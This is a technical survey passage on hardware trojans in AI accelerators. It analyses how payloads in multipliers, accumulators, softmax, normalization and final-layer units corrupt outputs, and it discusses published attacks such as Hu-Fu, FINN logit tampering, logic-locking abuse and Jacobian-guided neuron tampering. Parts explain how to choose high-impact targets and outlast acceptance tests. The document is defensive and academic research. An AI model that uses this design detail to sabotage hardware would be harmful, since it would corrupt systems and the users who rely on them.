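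### How far the error spreads

In a weight-stationary array, a payload that changes a cell's weight or product affects one output column across all input rows. In an output-stationary array, each cell computes a single output per tile, so the payload affects that one output in each tile.

Suppose a 256-by-256 array multiplies 512 input rows by a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, and one of its cells is malicious.

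| | Weight-stationary | Output-stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs, out of 2,097,152 | 8,192 | 32 |
| Input rows affected, out of 512 | 512 | 2 |
| Tampered products in each wrong output, out of 4,096 | 16 | 4,096 |
| Tampered products in total | 131,072 | 131,072 |

The cell computes the same number of products in both designs, so the total number of tampered products is the same. A payload that drops every product from that cell would make thousands of outputs slightly wrong in the weight-stationary array. In the output-stationary array, it would turn 32 outputs into exact zeros and leave the rest intact. If the 512 rows came from different users, the weight-stationary trojan would affect all of them. The output-stationary trojan would affect two, and which two would depend on where the scheduling software placed their rows.

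Errors also spread between layers, because each wrong output becomes an input to the next layer, where it can affect many more sums. *Monitor Placement for Fault Localization in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2023) notes that successive layers run on the same array, so the computation uses a faulty cell repeatedly.

*High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) notes that a fault has no effect when the faulty cell lies outside the part of the array in use. A final layer with ten classes needs only ten columns of a 256-column weight-stationary array, so a malicious cell in any of the other 246 columns could not directly alter the logits.

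Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, over an image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of where a certain pattern occurs. In the scheme Zhang and colleagues used, each column of the array computes a different channel, so one bad cell can corrupt a whole channel. They suggest this is one reason AlexNet was less tolerant of bypassed cells.

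The damage also depends on which part of the cell the attacker changes. If a trojan in a weight-stationary array alters the activation before the cell passes it on, every column to the right receives the wrong number. In the 2-by-2 example, suppose the top-left cell passes on 2 instead of 1. The first column is still correct, but the top-right cell computes 2×(−6) = −12, and the second column's output becomes −4 instead of 2. At the left edge of a large array, such a trojan could corrupt nearly every column.

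The effect of a payload that clears the running sum, by contrast, depends on the cell's row. Clearing the incoming sum would erase 255 products in the bottom row of a 256-row array, but none in the top row, which has no earlier sum to lose.

Agarwal, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two designs by injecting stuck bits into the MACs of a simulated array, for both matrix multiplication and convolution. They sorted the resulting errors into well-defined classes by spatial pattern.

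Position also matters in an adder tree. A tree that sums 256 products has 255 adders on eight levels. A payload that forces an adder's output to zero deletes two products if it is on the first level and all 256 if it is on the last. A payload that adds a constant changes the final sum by the same amount on any level, provided that the sum doesn't overflow.

### Which bit to change

A trojan that changes one of the highest bits of an accumulator can cause an error much larger than any normal sum. For example, 4,096 int8 products add up to at most 67,108,864, while bit 30 of a 32-bit accumulator, counting from bit 0, is worth 1,073,741,824, or 16 times as much. Forcing this bit to 1 adds about 1.07 billion to a normal sum that is zero or positive. It doesn't change a negative sum of normal size, because bit 30 is already 1. The trojan would have to flip the bit to damage both kinds of sum.

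An error this large can also cancel itself out. In the weight-stationary example above, each output is the total of 16 tiles, so a trojan that added 2³⁰ to the sum once per tile would add 2³⁴ in all. Because 2³⁴ is a multiple of 2³², a 32-bit accumulator that wraps around on overflow would still produce the correct result.

The attacker does not need an error as large as one in bit 30. When the hardware converts a sum back to eight bits for the next layer, it normally reduces anything above 127 to 127. Suppose a layer's scale maps a sum of 200,000 to 127, so that one output step corresponds to about 1,575. An error of 1,024 in the sum (bit 10) then moves the output by at most one step. An error of 131,072 (bit 17) moves it by about 83 steps, and anything much larger gives 127. A trojan could therefore use a middle bit to do nearly as much harm as with bit 30, while keeping the sum within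 its normal range.

In floating-point formats, changing an exponent bit has by far the widest range of effects. In bfloat16, 0.5 has the exponent code 126, which stands for 2⁻¹. Setting the top exponent bit adds 128 to the code and multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 (bfloat16) | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
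| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.504 |

Flipping the second exponent bit has almost the same effect as dropping the product, because the result is practically zero. If the top exponent bit is flipped instead, multiplying the resulting 1.7 × 10³⁸ by an activation of 2 or more gives a product larger than the format can hold, and the hardware normally produces infinity. Later steps may subtract one infinity from another, which gives "not a number", a code that spreads through every further calculation. A model that outputs this code is obviously broken, so this payload would suit sabotage better than a subtle attack.

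Shorter number formats limit the damage from flipping a single bit. In the 8-bit format E4M3, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 128. A trojan could still attack the wider accumulator that follows the multiplier.

### A second network hidden in the first

An attacker who also trains the model can choose which wrong answers result from dropping products. In *Hu-Fu*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2018) hid a small malicious network inside a normal one. They first trained a subset of the weights alone to give the wrong answers they wanted. Then they froze this subset and trained the remaining weights until the whole network worked normally. When triggered, the trojan replaces the products of the remaining weights with zero, leaving only the malicious network active.

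The subset has to fit the hardware. Some accelerators multiply all nine weights of a 3-by-3 filter at once and sum the products in an adder tree. For these, Li and colleagues kept the five weights in the central cross of each filter. For accelerators that process several input channels at once, the attack kept two channels out of every eight. In an adder tree, a switch at each unwanted product selects either the product or zero. In a MAC, which handles products one after another, a small circuit counts channels to determine which products to drop. On an FPGA, the attack can use the processing element's existing reset signal.

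On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tried to make the network mistake airplanes for cars and cars for airplanes. This worked for 92.6% of those images when they kept the cross and for 70.4% when they kept two channels in eight. With the trojan off, the networks' accuracy over all ten classes was 91.78% and 91.61%, compared with 91.79% for an ordinary network.

They also tried to make a face recognition system accept a stranger. They left one man out of the normal training set and trained the malicious part to identify ten pictures of him as someone else. With the trojan on, the system made this mistake for 78.9% of his pictures with the cross and 70% with the channels, while its accuracy on other people stayed above 99%. With the trojan off, it still made the mistake for 12.2% and 44.4% respectively, so the model edited with the channels would look suspicious even on hardware without the trojan.

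These results come from software simulations of the two modes, with a separate, simple estimate of the hardware overhead. They still show that a payload with no information about the input can produce a very specific error if the attacker controls the weights.

Li and colleagues argued that a hardware trojan alone could break a system or swap two outputs, but couldn't lower accuracy slightly without being noticed or make a network accept a particular stranger. The second limit is more convincing, because recognising one person is a hard task for a small circuit. HAMLOCK also relies on edited weights to recognise the attacker's pattern.

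### Wrong operands

A payload can also send the wrong numbers to the multipliers and adders without altering them. Replacing an input x with x′ changes the sum by w(x′ − x), and replacing a weight w with w′ changes it by (w′ − w)x. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues simulated this in a circuit that reads MNIST digits. Their trojan switches the wires that carry pixels or weights from memory to the convolution unit. They tested each version on 5,000 images with the trojan active.

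| Operands replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.64% |
| One pixel of the window | 96.96% |
| Five of nine pixels | 45.42% |
| All nine pixels | 11.4% |
| The weights | 6.32% |

The network tolerates one wrong pixel quite well, presumably because the other products in each sum are still correct. With the wrong weights, its accuracy falls below the 10% expected from guessing.

*SoWaF* (Odetola and Hasan, 2021) describes a trojan that reorders values already in a layer without changing them. The attacker's position and the rare-value trigger are much the same as in *FeSHI*. Once triggered, the trojan shuffles the channels of the layer's weights, so activations are multiplied by weights meant for other channels. In a layer without weights, it shuffles the output channels instead.

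In a small trial, shuffling the weights of a layer with three input and three output channels changed 72% of the output values by more than 95%. When the attack was built into two classifiers, the trojan fired on 5 to 9 of every 200 images. The reported results include the firing rate and the hardware overhead, but not the classifiers' remaining accuracy. Even if every firing caused a wrong answer, accuracy would fall by at most 4.5 percentage points.

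Shuffling can take extra memory, because the circuit must read weights out of their usual order. In one classifier, attacking a layer with 120 channels raised the number of memory blocks from 42 to 162. Shuffling the outputs of a simpler layer needed no additional blocks.

### Tampering with the logits

Errors in the last layer directly affect the answer, so an attacker who targets it needs to know very little about the model. The FINN trojan by Ahmed and colleagues sits in this layer. FINN computes each layer in a matrix-vector activation unit, which multiplies, sums and then applies any activation function. The final unit normally sends its ten logits straight to the circuit that picks the highest. The tampered unit first stores them until all ten are available. If the counter has reached its target, the payload changes one or two of them before sending them on.

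The payloads that raise or lower a logit change the score of class 3 by 255, though lowering stops at zero. The networks in the test use one-bit weights and activations, which keep the logits small, so a change of 255 is enormous. With the counter set to 5, the periodic and persistent modes gave these results:

| Payload | Mode | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
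| Raise class 3 | Periodic | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise class 3 | Persistent | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two classes | Periodic | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two classes | Persistent | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower class 3 | Periodic | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower class 3 | Persistent | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Simple arithmetic predicts most of these numbers. If a Trojan forces the MNIST network to answer "3" on every fifth image, accuracy should be about 10% on those images and 92.96% on the rest, or 76.4% overall. Swapping two of the ten classes should turn about a fifth of the correct answers into errors, leaving 74.4% accuracy. An attacker could therefore choose roughly how much to reduce accuracy without seeing the model. The mildest version lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.9 points, which contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that hardware alone can't degrade a network slightly.

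A test with many images, unlike FINN's single-input check, would trigger all of these payloads, but it might not reveal the mildest one. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 1.2 points, more than this payload does. To detect it, the tester would have to compare each answer with the original software model's. The trojan would fire 200 times, and about a tenth of those images would normally be assigned to class 3, so about 20 answers would differ.

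An attacker could outlast such a test by using a longer count, as Ahmed and colleagues suggest, and their measured speeds indicate that this would be easy. The MNIST circuit handles about 738,000 images a second, so a 36-bit counter would outlast a full day of continuous testing. A 28-bit counter would be enough for the slower CIFAR-10 circuit.

A payload can also change how certain the network appears to be without changing its answer. If a trojan halves every logit, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The first class still wins, but its probability after softmax drops from 0.665 to 0.506. In a system that sends uncertain cases to a person, this could greatly increase the reviewers' workload. Adding the same constant to all the logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

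*Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks*, by Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini, presents eight trojans designed for goals that include lowering a network's confidence and causing wrong answers. It reports a 100% success rate for every goal on MNIST. The attacker does not need the model or control of the design software, and the trojans are not specific to one accelerator architecture.

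Most of these demonstrations use small image classifiers. *Stealthy Hardware Trojans in AI Accelerators*, a 2026 article by Dharavath and colleagues, extends such attacks to accelerators for transformers, the type of network behind language models. Ahmed and colleagues, who cite the article, say the attacks severely reduce accuracy with very little added hardware.

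## What can it do inside the units for activation functions, softmax and normalization?

An accelerator sends its results through nonlinearity units between matrix multiplications. These units do a small share of the arithmetic, but a chip has few of them, and in a language model every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through them in every layer.

Researchers have demonstrated trojans in the activation functions of image classifiers and spiking networks. No one seems to have published a demonstration with measured results for the softmax, GELU and normalization units of transformers. The closest candidate is the article by Dharavath and colleagues on trojans in transformer accelerators, but Ahmed and colleagues, who cite it, don't mention which circuits it attacks. The claims below about these units are therefore based on the units' equations and on experiments with random errors.

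### How the units are built

Peltekis, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2024), in *Reusing Softmax Hardware Unit for GELU Computation in Transformers*, describe a typical softmax unit. It works in five steps:

1. Comparators find the largest score.
2. The unit subtracts this maximum from every score, so the largest becomes 0 and the others are negative.
3. Each score has its own circuit, or lane, that computes the exponential. It splits a power of two as in the earlier example, and eight straight-line pieces approximate the fractional part.
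4. An adder tree sums the exponentials.
5. The unit takes the logarithm of the sum, subtracts it from every score from step 2, and computes the exponentials again. Subtracting a logarithm has the same effect as dividing by the sum.

Peltekis and colleagues built versions with 8 and 32 lanes. An error in a lane's second exponential (step 5) affects only that lane's score, but an error in its first exponential (step 3) affects the whole row of scores because it enters the sum. An error in the maximum or in the logarithm of the sum also affects the whole row.

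The same unit can also compute GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use. GELU multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1. This number is approximately the first output of a softmax over the two scores k and −k, where k = √(2/π) × (z + 0.044715z³). For z = 1, k is 0.834 and the first softmax output is 0.841, so GELU(1) is 0.841. A 32-lane unit can compute either one softmax over 32 scores or 16 GELUs at once, and adding GELU support increases the softmax unit's area by about 10%. A trojan in one of the unit's exponential circuits could therefore affect both the attention layers, which use softmax, and the feed-forward layers, which use GELU.

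*Hardware-Efficient Softmax and Layer Normalization with Guaranteed Normalization for Edge Devices* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a much smaller design that handles one score per clock tick. The design computes exponentials with two lookup tables, the first with 7 entries and the second with 8. To find e⁻¹⁹, for example, it multiplies e⁻¹⁶ from the first table by e⁻³ from the second. If the entries in the second table were used equally often, altering one would corrupt one exponential in eight.

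Their second circuit performs layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a token's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. The circuit sums the coordinates and their squares, computes the variance, and finds its reciprocal square root by Newton's method. It then multiplies every coordinate by this one number. RMS normalization, common in newer language models, doesn't subtract the average.

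In *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI*, Belano, Tortorella and colleagues (2024) explain why designers add such units. When ordinary processor cores computed softmax and GELU, quadrupling the size of the matrix array made a vision transformer only 2.54 times as fast, because the array kept waiting for the cores. The team added one softmax and GELU unit to serve an array of 192 processing elements. The unit takes up 3.22% of the area of the cluster, which also includes memory and eight processor cores.

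These units can be large even when there are few of them. *LENS* (2026) gives figures for an FPGA accelerator with two layer normalization units and one softmax unit. Together, these three units use 13% as many lookup tables as one of the accelerator's systolic arrays, but 155% as many of the FPGA's built-in multiplier blocks. *LENS* proposes replacing both functions with tiny neural networks, which would make these special circuits unnecessary.

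Because many operations share one of these units, a trojan in it can affect much of a model's computation. A model with 32 transformer blocks and two normalizations per block would send every token through a single normalization unit 64 times, whereas one cell of a 256-by-256 array performs about one product in 65,536. Larger chips repeat the whole cluster, though. In the 64-cluster mesh that Belano and colleagues analysed, a trojan in one cluster's unit would affect only a small part of the work, unless the attacker had changed the design and so put the trojan in every cluster. GPUs, by contrast, usually compute exponentials in many small special-function units and do the rest of a softmax with ordinary adders and multipliers.

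### ReLU, sigmoid and GELU

An activation function takes one number and returns one number, so a single wrong result changes one neuron's output. In the first worked example, the second row of the layer's sums was (43, −2), and ReLU turned it into (43, 0). A trojan that disabled the sign check would pass on −2, and each sum the next layer computes from that row would be wrong by −2 times a weight.

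The function's range limits how large an error a trojan can cause. A sigmoid output can be wrong by at most 1 as long as it stays between 0 and 1. In the GELU unit above, an error in the softmax can only move the result to a value between 0 and z. For z = −3, the correct answer is about −0.004 and the worst possible answer is −3. ReLU has no upper limit, so a trojan there can output the largest number the format can hold.

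A permanent change in a shared unit affects many neurons, even though each wrong result affects only one. The earlier sigmoid example used a line from 0.5 to 0.731 for inputs between 0 and 1. If a trojan reversed this line's slope, an input of 0.5 would give 0.384 instead of 0.616, and the unit would return a wrong result for every neuron with an input in this range.

Activation functions can also remove or shrink earlier errors. ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum, so an error in a negative sum disappears if the sum stays negative. The sigmoid shrinks a small input error to a quarter of its size or less, because its slope is never more than 1/4.

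### Which elements matter most in an image classifier?

In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025) put one trojan at a time into accelerators for three small networks that classified traffic signs in greyscale photographs. The networks, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and GhostNet, used the activation function ReLU6, which limits its output to between 0 and 6 so that short number formats can hold it.

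Each ReLU6, pooling or convolutional layer had 16 processing elements. Four handled the centre of the image, where the sign usually is, and twelve handled the border. If the elements shared the work equally, a tampered element changed about a sixteenth of one layer's values.

| Location of the trojan | Payload | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4–9% |
| Convolution, batch normalization or fully connected layer | Multiplier switches to low precision | 4–14% |
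| Max pooling, border | Picks the smallest value instead of the largest | 8–12% |
| Max pooling, centre | Picks the smallest value instead of the largest | 16–35% |
| ReLU6, border | Output goes outside 0 to 6 | 68–73% |
| ReLU6, centre | Output goes outside 0 to 6 | 73–91% |
| Final classification | Picks the lowest score instead of the highest | 100% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the classification, ReLU6 and max pooling elements are the most vulnerable, and they used this conclusion to choose which elements to duplicate. However, the payloads differ too much in strength for a fair comparison. The attack on the multipliers was very mild, since it only slightly lowered the precision of one multiplier in networks that already used approximate ones. Earlier experiments with stuck bits and wrong operands showed that multiplier errors can ruin a network. The 100% result was almost guaranteed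 because the lowest score hardly ever belongs to the right class.

A tampered pooling element still outputs a real value from the same patch of the image, while a tampered ReLU6 element outputs numbers that the later layers never received in training. Even at the image border, where there is little useful content, these numbers made the network misclassify about 70% of images.

### Logic locking and the wrong key

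Logic locking is a defence against dishonest foundries. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key and withholds the key from the foundry. After manufacture, the designer loads the correct key into each chip. With a wrong key, the chip gives some wrong results, so the foundry can't make extra copies and sell them as working chips.

Attackers learned to recover keys with a solver that compares the locked design with a working chip. The more inputs each wrong key corrupts, the faster the solver can eliminate wrong keys. Designers responded by making every wrong key corrupt very few inputs, only one in 2ᵏ for a k-bit key in two well-known schemes.

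Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, noticed that this makes a chip with a wrong key resemble one with a trojan. The chip with the wrong key works properly except on a few inputs, which the key determines. In their scenario, a foundry makes extra chips, activates them with a carefully chosen wrong key and sells them on the grey market. The foundry adds no gates, so comparing these chips with the designer's layout would show no difference.

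Xu and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on three networks. In each, they locked the nonlinearity of one hardware neuron, which computed one randomly chosen neuron of the model. A wrong key adds a large error whenever the neuron's value falls within a narrow range, which depends on the key. The neuron tends to take different values for different classes, so a well-chosen key makes the error occur mostly for one class. To find such a key, they froze all the weights and trained the key as if it were a weight.

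| Network | Class attacked | Change in accuracy on that class | Largest fall in any other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 1 | −37.4 points | −22.0 points |
| Small network, MNIST digits | 6 | −41.9 points | −7.4 points |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1 | −50.6 points | −7.5 points |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | −65.0 points | −4.9 points |
| ResNeXt29, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1 | −69.5 points | −5.0 points |
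| ResNeXt29, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | −78.6 points | −5.9 points |

Most other classes changed by less than five points. The attack was more precise in the larger networks. It worked just as well on ResNeXt29 when the locked hardware computed three or five of the model's neurons instead of one.

Xu and colleagues also tried to choose which wrong answer ResNet18 would give, but the chosen answer became only 1.15 percentage points more likely on average. The key controls when the error occurs but not how large it is, so the attacker can't adjust the error to favour a particular class.

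This attack is hard to hide because overall accuracy falls by about 9 points when one of ten classes loses 70 to 80 points, and an ordinary test on a few hundred images would reveal that drop. The attacker also needs a working chip with its test port enabled, to read the inputs and outputs of individual neurons. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker with this access doesn't need to know the model's weights, but their experiments used complete models in software, so they didn't test that claim.

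### A neuron that never stops firing

A neuron in a spiking network adds up incoming pulses and fires its own pulse when the total reaches a threshold. This threshold is the network's nonlinearity. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* describes a trojan that overrides it. After a rare sequence of pulses triggers the trojan, one neuron fires at every time step, whatever its input, and never returns to normal.

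In an analog chip, the payload is one switch that keeps a transistor permanently on. The digital version sits between the circuit that updates the neurons and the one that sends out their pulses. At each time step, it passes the genuine pulses through, then inserts a false one as if from the chosen neuron. The other neurons keep working correctly, but they receive the false pulses.

The researchers built the digital version into a first-layer neuron of an FPGA accelerator that recognises the four suits of playing cards. Accuracy fell from 85% to 25% because the network classified every card as hearts. The trojan used 62 extra lookup tables and raised power use from 3.516 to 3.517 watts.

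Before choosing the payload, the researchers simulated faults in every neuron of three other networks. They made each neuron either permanently silent or permanently active. Permanent activity was always the worst case. In the gesture network, silencing a neuron caused at least one new error for 2,501 of the 25,099 neurons, while permanent activity did so for 22,877. The damage depended heavily on the layer, as the results for the most harmful neuron in each layer show:

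| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.0 points | 0.6 points | 2.0 points | 89.3 points | 89.3 points |
| Hand gestures | 69.3 points | 2.7 points | 77.3 points | 77.3 points | – |
| Spoken digits | 71.4 points | 66.4 points | 70.2 points | 72.1 points | – |

An attacker therefore can't rely on corrupting a random neuron. In the published scenario, the accelerator's supplier also trains the customer's model, finds the neuron that does the most harm when corrupted, and adjusts the compiler so that the tampered hardware computes that neuron.

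### Softmax

For each token, an attention layer computes scores for the other tokens. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the layer outputs a weighted average of the vectors that represent those tokens.

The odds of token i are its weight divided by the total weight of all the other tokens, which equals e^(xᵢ) divided by the sum of the other tokens' exponentials. Adding b to the score xᵢ therefore multiplies the odds by e^b.

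| Error b in one score | Odds multiplied by | A weight of 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

An error of 5 is enough to make a nearly irrelevant token dominate the average. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to the last score changes the weights to 0.047, 0.017 and 0.936. In hardware that computes the exponential as a power of two and splits the exponent into whole-number and fractional parts, flipping the bit worth 8 in the whole-number part multiplies or divides the exponential by 256, which is a slightly larger effect.

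The effect depends on where in the unit the error occurs. If the trojan adds 5 before the search for the maximum, the change has its full effect. After that step, no correct exponential is larger than 1, so the circuit may be unable to represent a larger number. In such a unit, a trojan could raise the last exponential only to 1, the same as the top score's exponential, and the weights would be 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422.

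A wrong maximum has no effect in exact arithmetic, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In a real unit, rounding can make it matter. If the maximum is 20 too high, the largest exponential is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a 16-bit fraction rounds to zero, so the unit has to divide zero by zero.

An error in the sum multiplies the whole row by the same wrong factor, as *FT-Transformer* (2025) notes in its analysis of random faults in attention. Some units create another opportunity for this error because they keep a running maximum instead of searching for the maximum first. Belano and colleagues explain that whenever such a unit finds a new maximum, it has to multiply the sum so far by the exponential of the old maximum minus the new one. Suppose the scores 0, 1 and 2 arrive in that order. The running sum should go from 1 to 1.368 to 1.503. If a trojan skipped the last correction,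 the sum would be 2.368 and all three weights would be 37% too small. The tokens would keep their relative importance, but this part of the layer would contribute less to the model's calculations.

A simple check on the sum of the weights could catch the skipped correction, which makes them add up to 0.635 instead of 1. The check would miss the falsified score, because weights computed from it still add up to 1.

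### Normalization

An error in the reciprocal square root multiplies every coordinate of a token's vector by the same wrong factor, before the layer adds any fixed offset. In the earlier example, Newton's method improved a rough guess of 0.4 for 1/√4 to 0.472 and then 0.498. If a trojan skipped the second improvement, all the coordinates, often 4,096 or more, would be about 5% too small.

In an attention layer, the error affects each score twice, because a score is the product of a "query" and a "key" that are both computed from normalized vectors. Doubling the reciprocal square root, which takes one flipped exponent bit, makes the scores four times as large. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 8, 4 and 0, and the top token's weight rises from 0.665 to 0.982. Halving the reciprocal square root lowers this weight to 0.419, so the model attends to all three tokens more evenly. Some newer models normalize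 queries and keys again before multiplying them, which would cancel the error unless the trojan also affected that step.

Most language models normalize each token's vector once more before computing the logits. An error there usually multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor, which leaves the most likely next word unchanged. If the system picks words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, smaller logits make its choices more random and larger ones make them more predictable.

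Normalization can also spread an error that started in a multiplier. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates with a root mean square of 1, and an error turns a coordinate near zero into 640. The root mean square rises to about 10, so normalization shrinks every other coordinate to about a tenth of its correct value. Language models already have a few very large values, known as massive activations, that dominate this calculation.

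### Which errors do later layers absorb?

Some errors cancel out. For example, if an error multiplies a token's whole vector by a single factor, normalization removes that factor, apart from the slight effect of a tiny constant in its formula. This cancellation is seldom complete inside a transformer block, because the block adds its result to its input and an error in the result scales only that part of the sum.

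For other errors, the best evidence comes from experiments with random bit flips. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, flipped bits in the matrix products of two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. Errors in the last matrix product of the attention layer or the feed-forward layer did much more harm than errors elsewhere. A normalization follows each of these products, and *ReaLM* showed that one large error before it changed the whole vector. A few such errors ruined the results, though the models tolerated many small ones. Errors in the scores before softmax stayed confined, because the attention weights that softmax produces always lie between 0 and 1.

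Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, also found that the last feed-forward matrix was the most sensitive part of a block, but they argue that this is because it compresses a long vector into a short one, which concentrates the error. Xie and colleagues' explanation fits the evidence better, because the last attention matrix was also sensitive even though it doesn't shorten the vector.

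Huang and colleagues found that errors in the last few blocks of a language model did somewhat more damage than errors in earlier blocks. On a set of science questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 85.2% without errors. With one bit flipped during the calculation of the first output token, it scored 81.3–82.2% if the error was in one of the first 29 blocks and 80.2–80.4% if it was in the last three. They conclude that early and middle blocks correct errors and only the last three or four let them through. That is stronger than their results justify, because errors in the first 29 blocks lowered the score by most of the amount that errors in the last three did. Xie and colleagues found the earlier layers slightly more vulnerable, perhaps because they injected many errors while the model was reading the prompt, and every later token depends on this stage.

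*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected 5,000 random faults into each of several models and found that layer normalization was the least vulnerable component. This is compatible with the derivation above, because normalizing 4,096 coordinates takes thousands of additions and multiplications but only one reciprocal square root. A random fault will rarely hit the reciprocal square root, but an attacker can target it.

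A trojan can also repeat a small error for every token in every layer, which experiments with single bit flips don't test. Approximate hardware is a closer comparison, because its errors are small and permanent. Choi and colleagues cite a design that approximates softmax, GELU and layer normalization. It worsened a language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 13.68%. Approximating only softmax and GELU worsened it by 3.29%, so normalization seems to have caused most of the damage. Choi and colleagues' own circuits, which keep the softmax total and the normalized spread at 1, raised perplexity only from 13.72 to 13.74. They say classification tasks usually tolerate errors of this kind, because the right answer still gets the highest score. A customer who tested a tampered chip only on such tasks could therefore miss a payload that degrades generated text.

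## How few wrong values can change a network's answer?

A classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so an error changes the answer only if another class ends up with the highest logit. *MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026) defines the margin as the gap between the two highest logits. If a network's logits are 5.0 for cat, 3.8 for dog and 1.0 for truck, the margin is 1.2.

A trojan in the last layer could change the answer by raising the dog logit by more than 1.2, raising the truck logit by more than 4.0, or lowering the cat logit by more than 1.2. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019) derives the same conditions for a fault in one of the last layer's offsets. The trojan by Ahmed and colleagues added 255 to one logit, far more than any margin in their networks, so one wrong value was enough to change the answer.

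### From a hidden neuron to the logits

An error in an earlier layer reaches the logits through all the layers in between. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each neuron affects each logit. Its entry Jₖⱼ is the amount by which logit k rises when neuron j rises by one unit. If each neuron j changes by a small amount Δhⱼ, class k overtakes the leading class t when

Σⱼ (Jₖⱼ − Jₜⱼ) Δhⱼ > zₜ − zₖ

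The left side is how much the changes raise the logit of k relative to that of t, and the right side is the gap between the two logits. The formula is exact if only additions and multiplications by fixed weights follow the changed values. Otherwise it is an approximation, because a large change can switch later ReLUs on or off.

Suppose three hidden neurons in the network above have these effects:

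| Neuron | Effect on cat | Effect on dog | Effect on truck | Dog draws level with cat at | Truck draws level with cat at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +2 | +40 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +12 | +10 |
| C | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | −4 | −10 |

An attacker who wants any wrong answer can raise A by slightly more than 2. To get "truck" by changing one neuron, the attacker has to raise B by more than 10. Changing either of the other two neurons can't produce "truck", because "dog" would become the top answer first.

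Limits on the neurons' values can make the attack much harder. Suppose the neurons use tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and A, B and C currently hold 0.2, −0.5 and 0.5. Then A can rise by at most 0.8, B can rise by at most 1.5, and C can fall by at most 1.5. Together these changes close 0.48 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 1.08 of the gap of 1.2, so the network still answers "cat".

### The first study of trojans in neural networks

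In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, the first study of hardware trojans in neural networks, Clements and Lao (2018) used the Jacobian to choose which neurons to tamper with. In their scenario, a company sends out a chip design with a trained network built in. An attacker in the supply chain knows all the weights but has no training or test data, and wants one chosen input to get a wrong answer while every other answer stays the same. For example, a diagnostic device might misdiagnose selected patients so that someone can sell more of a drug.

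Clements and Lao adapted an existing attack that changes as few pixels of an image as possible:

1. The attacker picks a layer and runs the chosen input through the network. The values entering that layer become the trigger.
2. The attacker computes the Jacobian from the layer's neurons to the logits.
3. Each neuron gets a score, called its saliency. For an untargeted attack (any wrong answer will do), the score is high if raising the neuron lowers the leading logit and raises the others. For a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong answer, it is high if raising the neuron lowers the leading logit, raises the target's and keeps the rest low.
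4. The attacker raises the neuron with the highest score, recomputes the scores and repeats until the answer changes. A neuron that reaches its limit drops out.

The targeted version also has a second score for choosing neurons to lower.

They tested the method on seven-layer networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with accuracies above 99% and 80%. Some networks used tanh, which bounds the changes, and others used ReLU, which has no upper limit. Clements and Lao report the share of each layer's neurons that the attack changed. Converted into approximate counts, these are the averages for ReLU networks with a real test image as the trigger:

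| Layer | MNIST: neurons in layer | Changed, untargeted | Changed, targeted | CIFAR-10: neurons in layer | Changed, untargeted | Changed, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 27 | 28 | 28,800 | 81 | 98 |
| 2 | 31,360 | 25 | 19 | 50,176 | 216 | 266 |
| 3 | 11,760 | 5 | 16 | 18,432 | 66 | 98 |
| 4 | 15,680 | 20 | 14 | 2,048 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 5,880 | 2 | 23 | 1,024 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 150 | 1 | 3 | 180 | 1 | 4 |
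| 7 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

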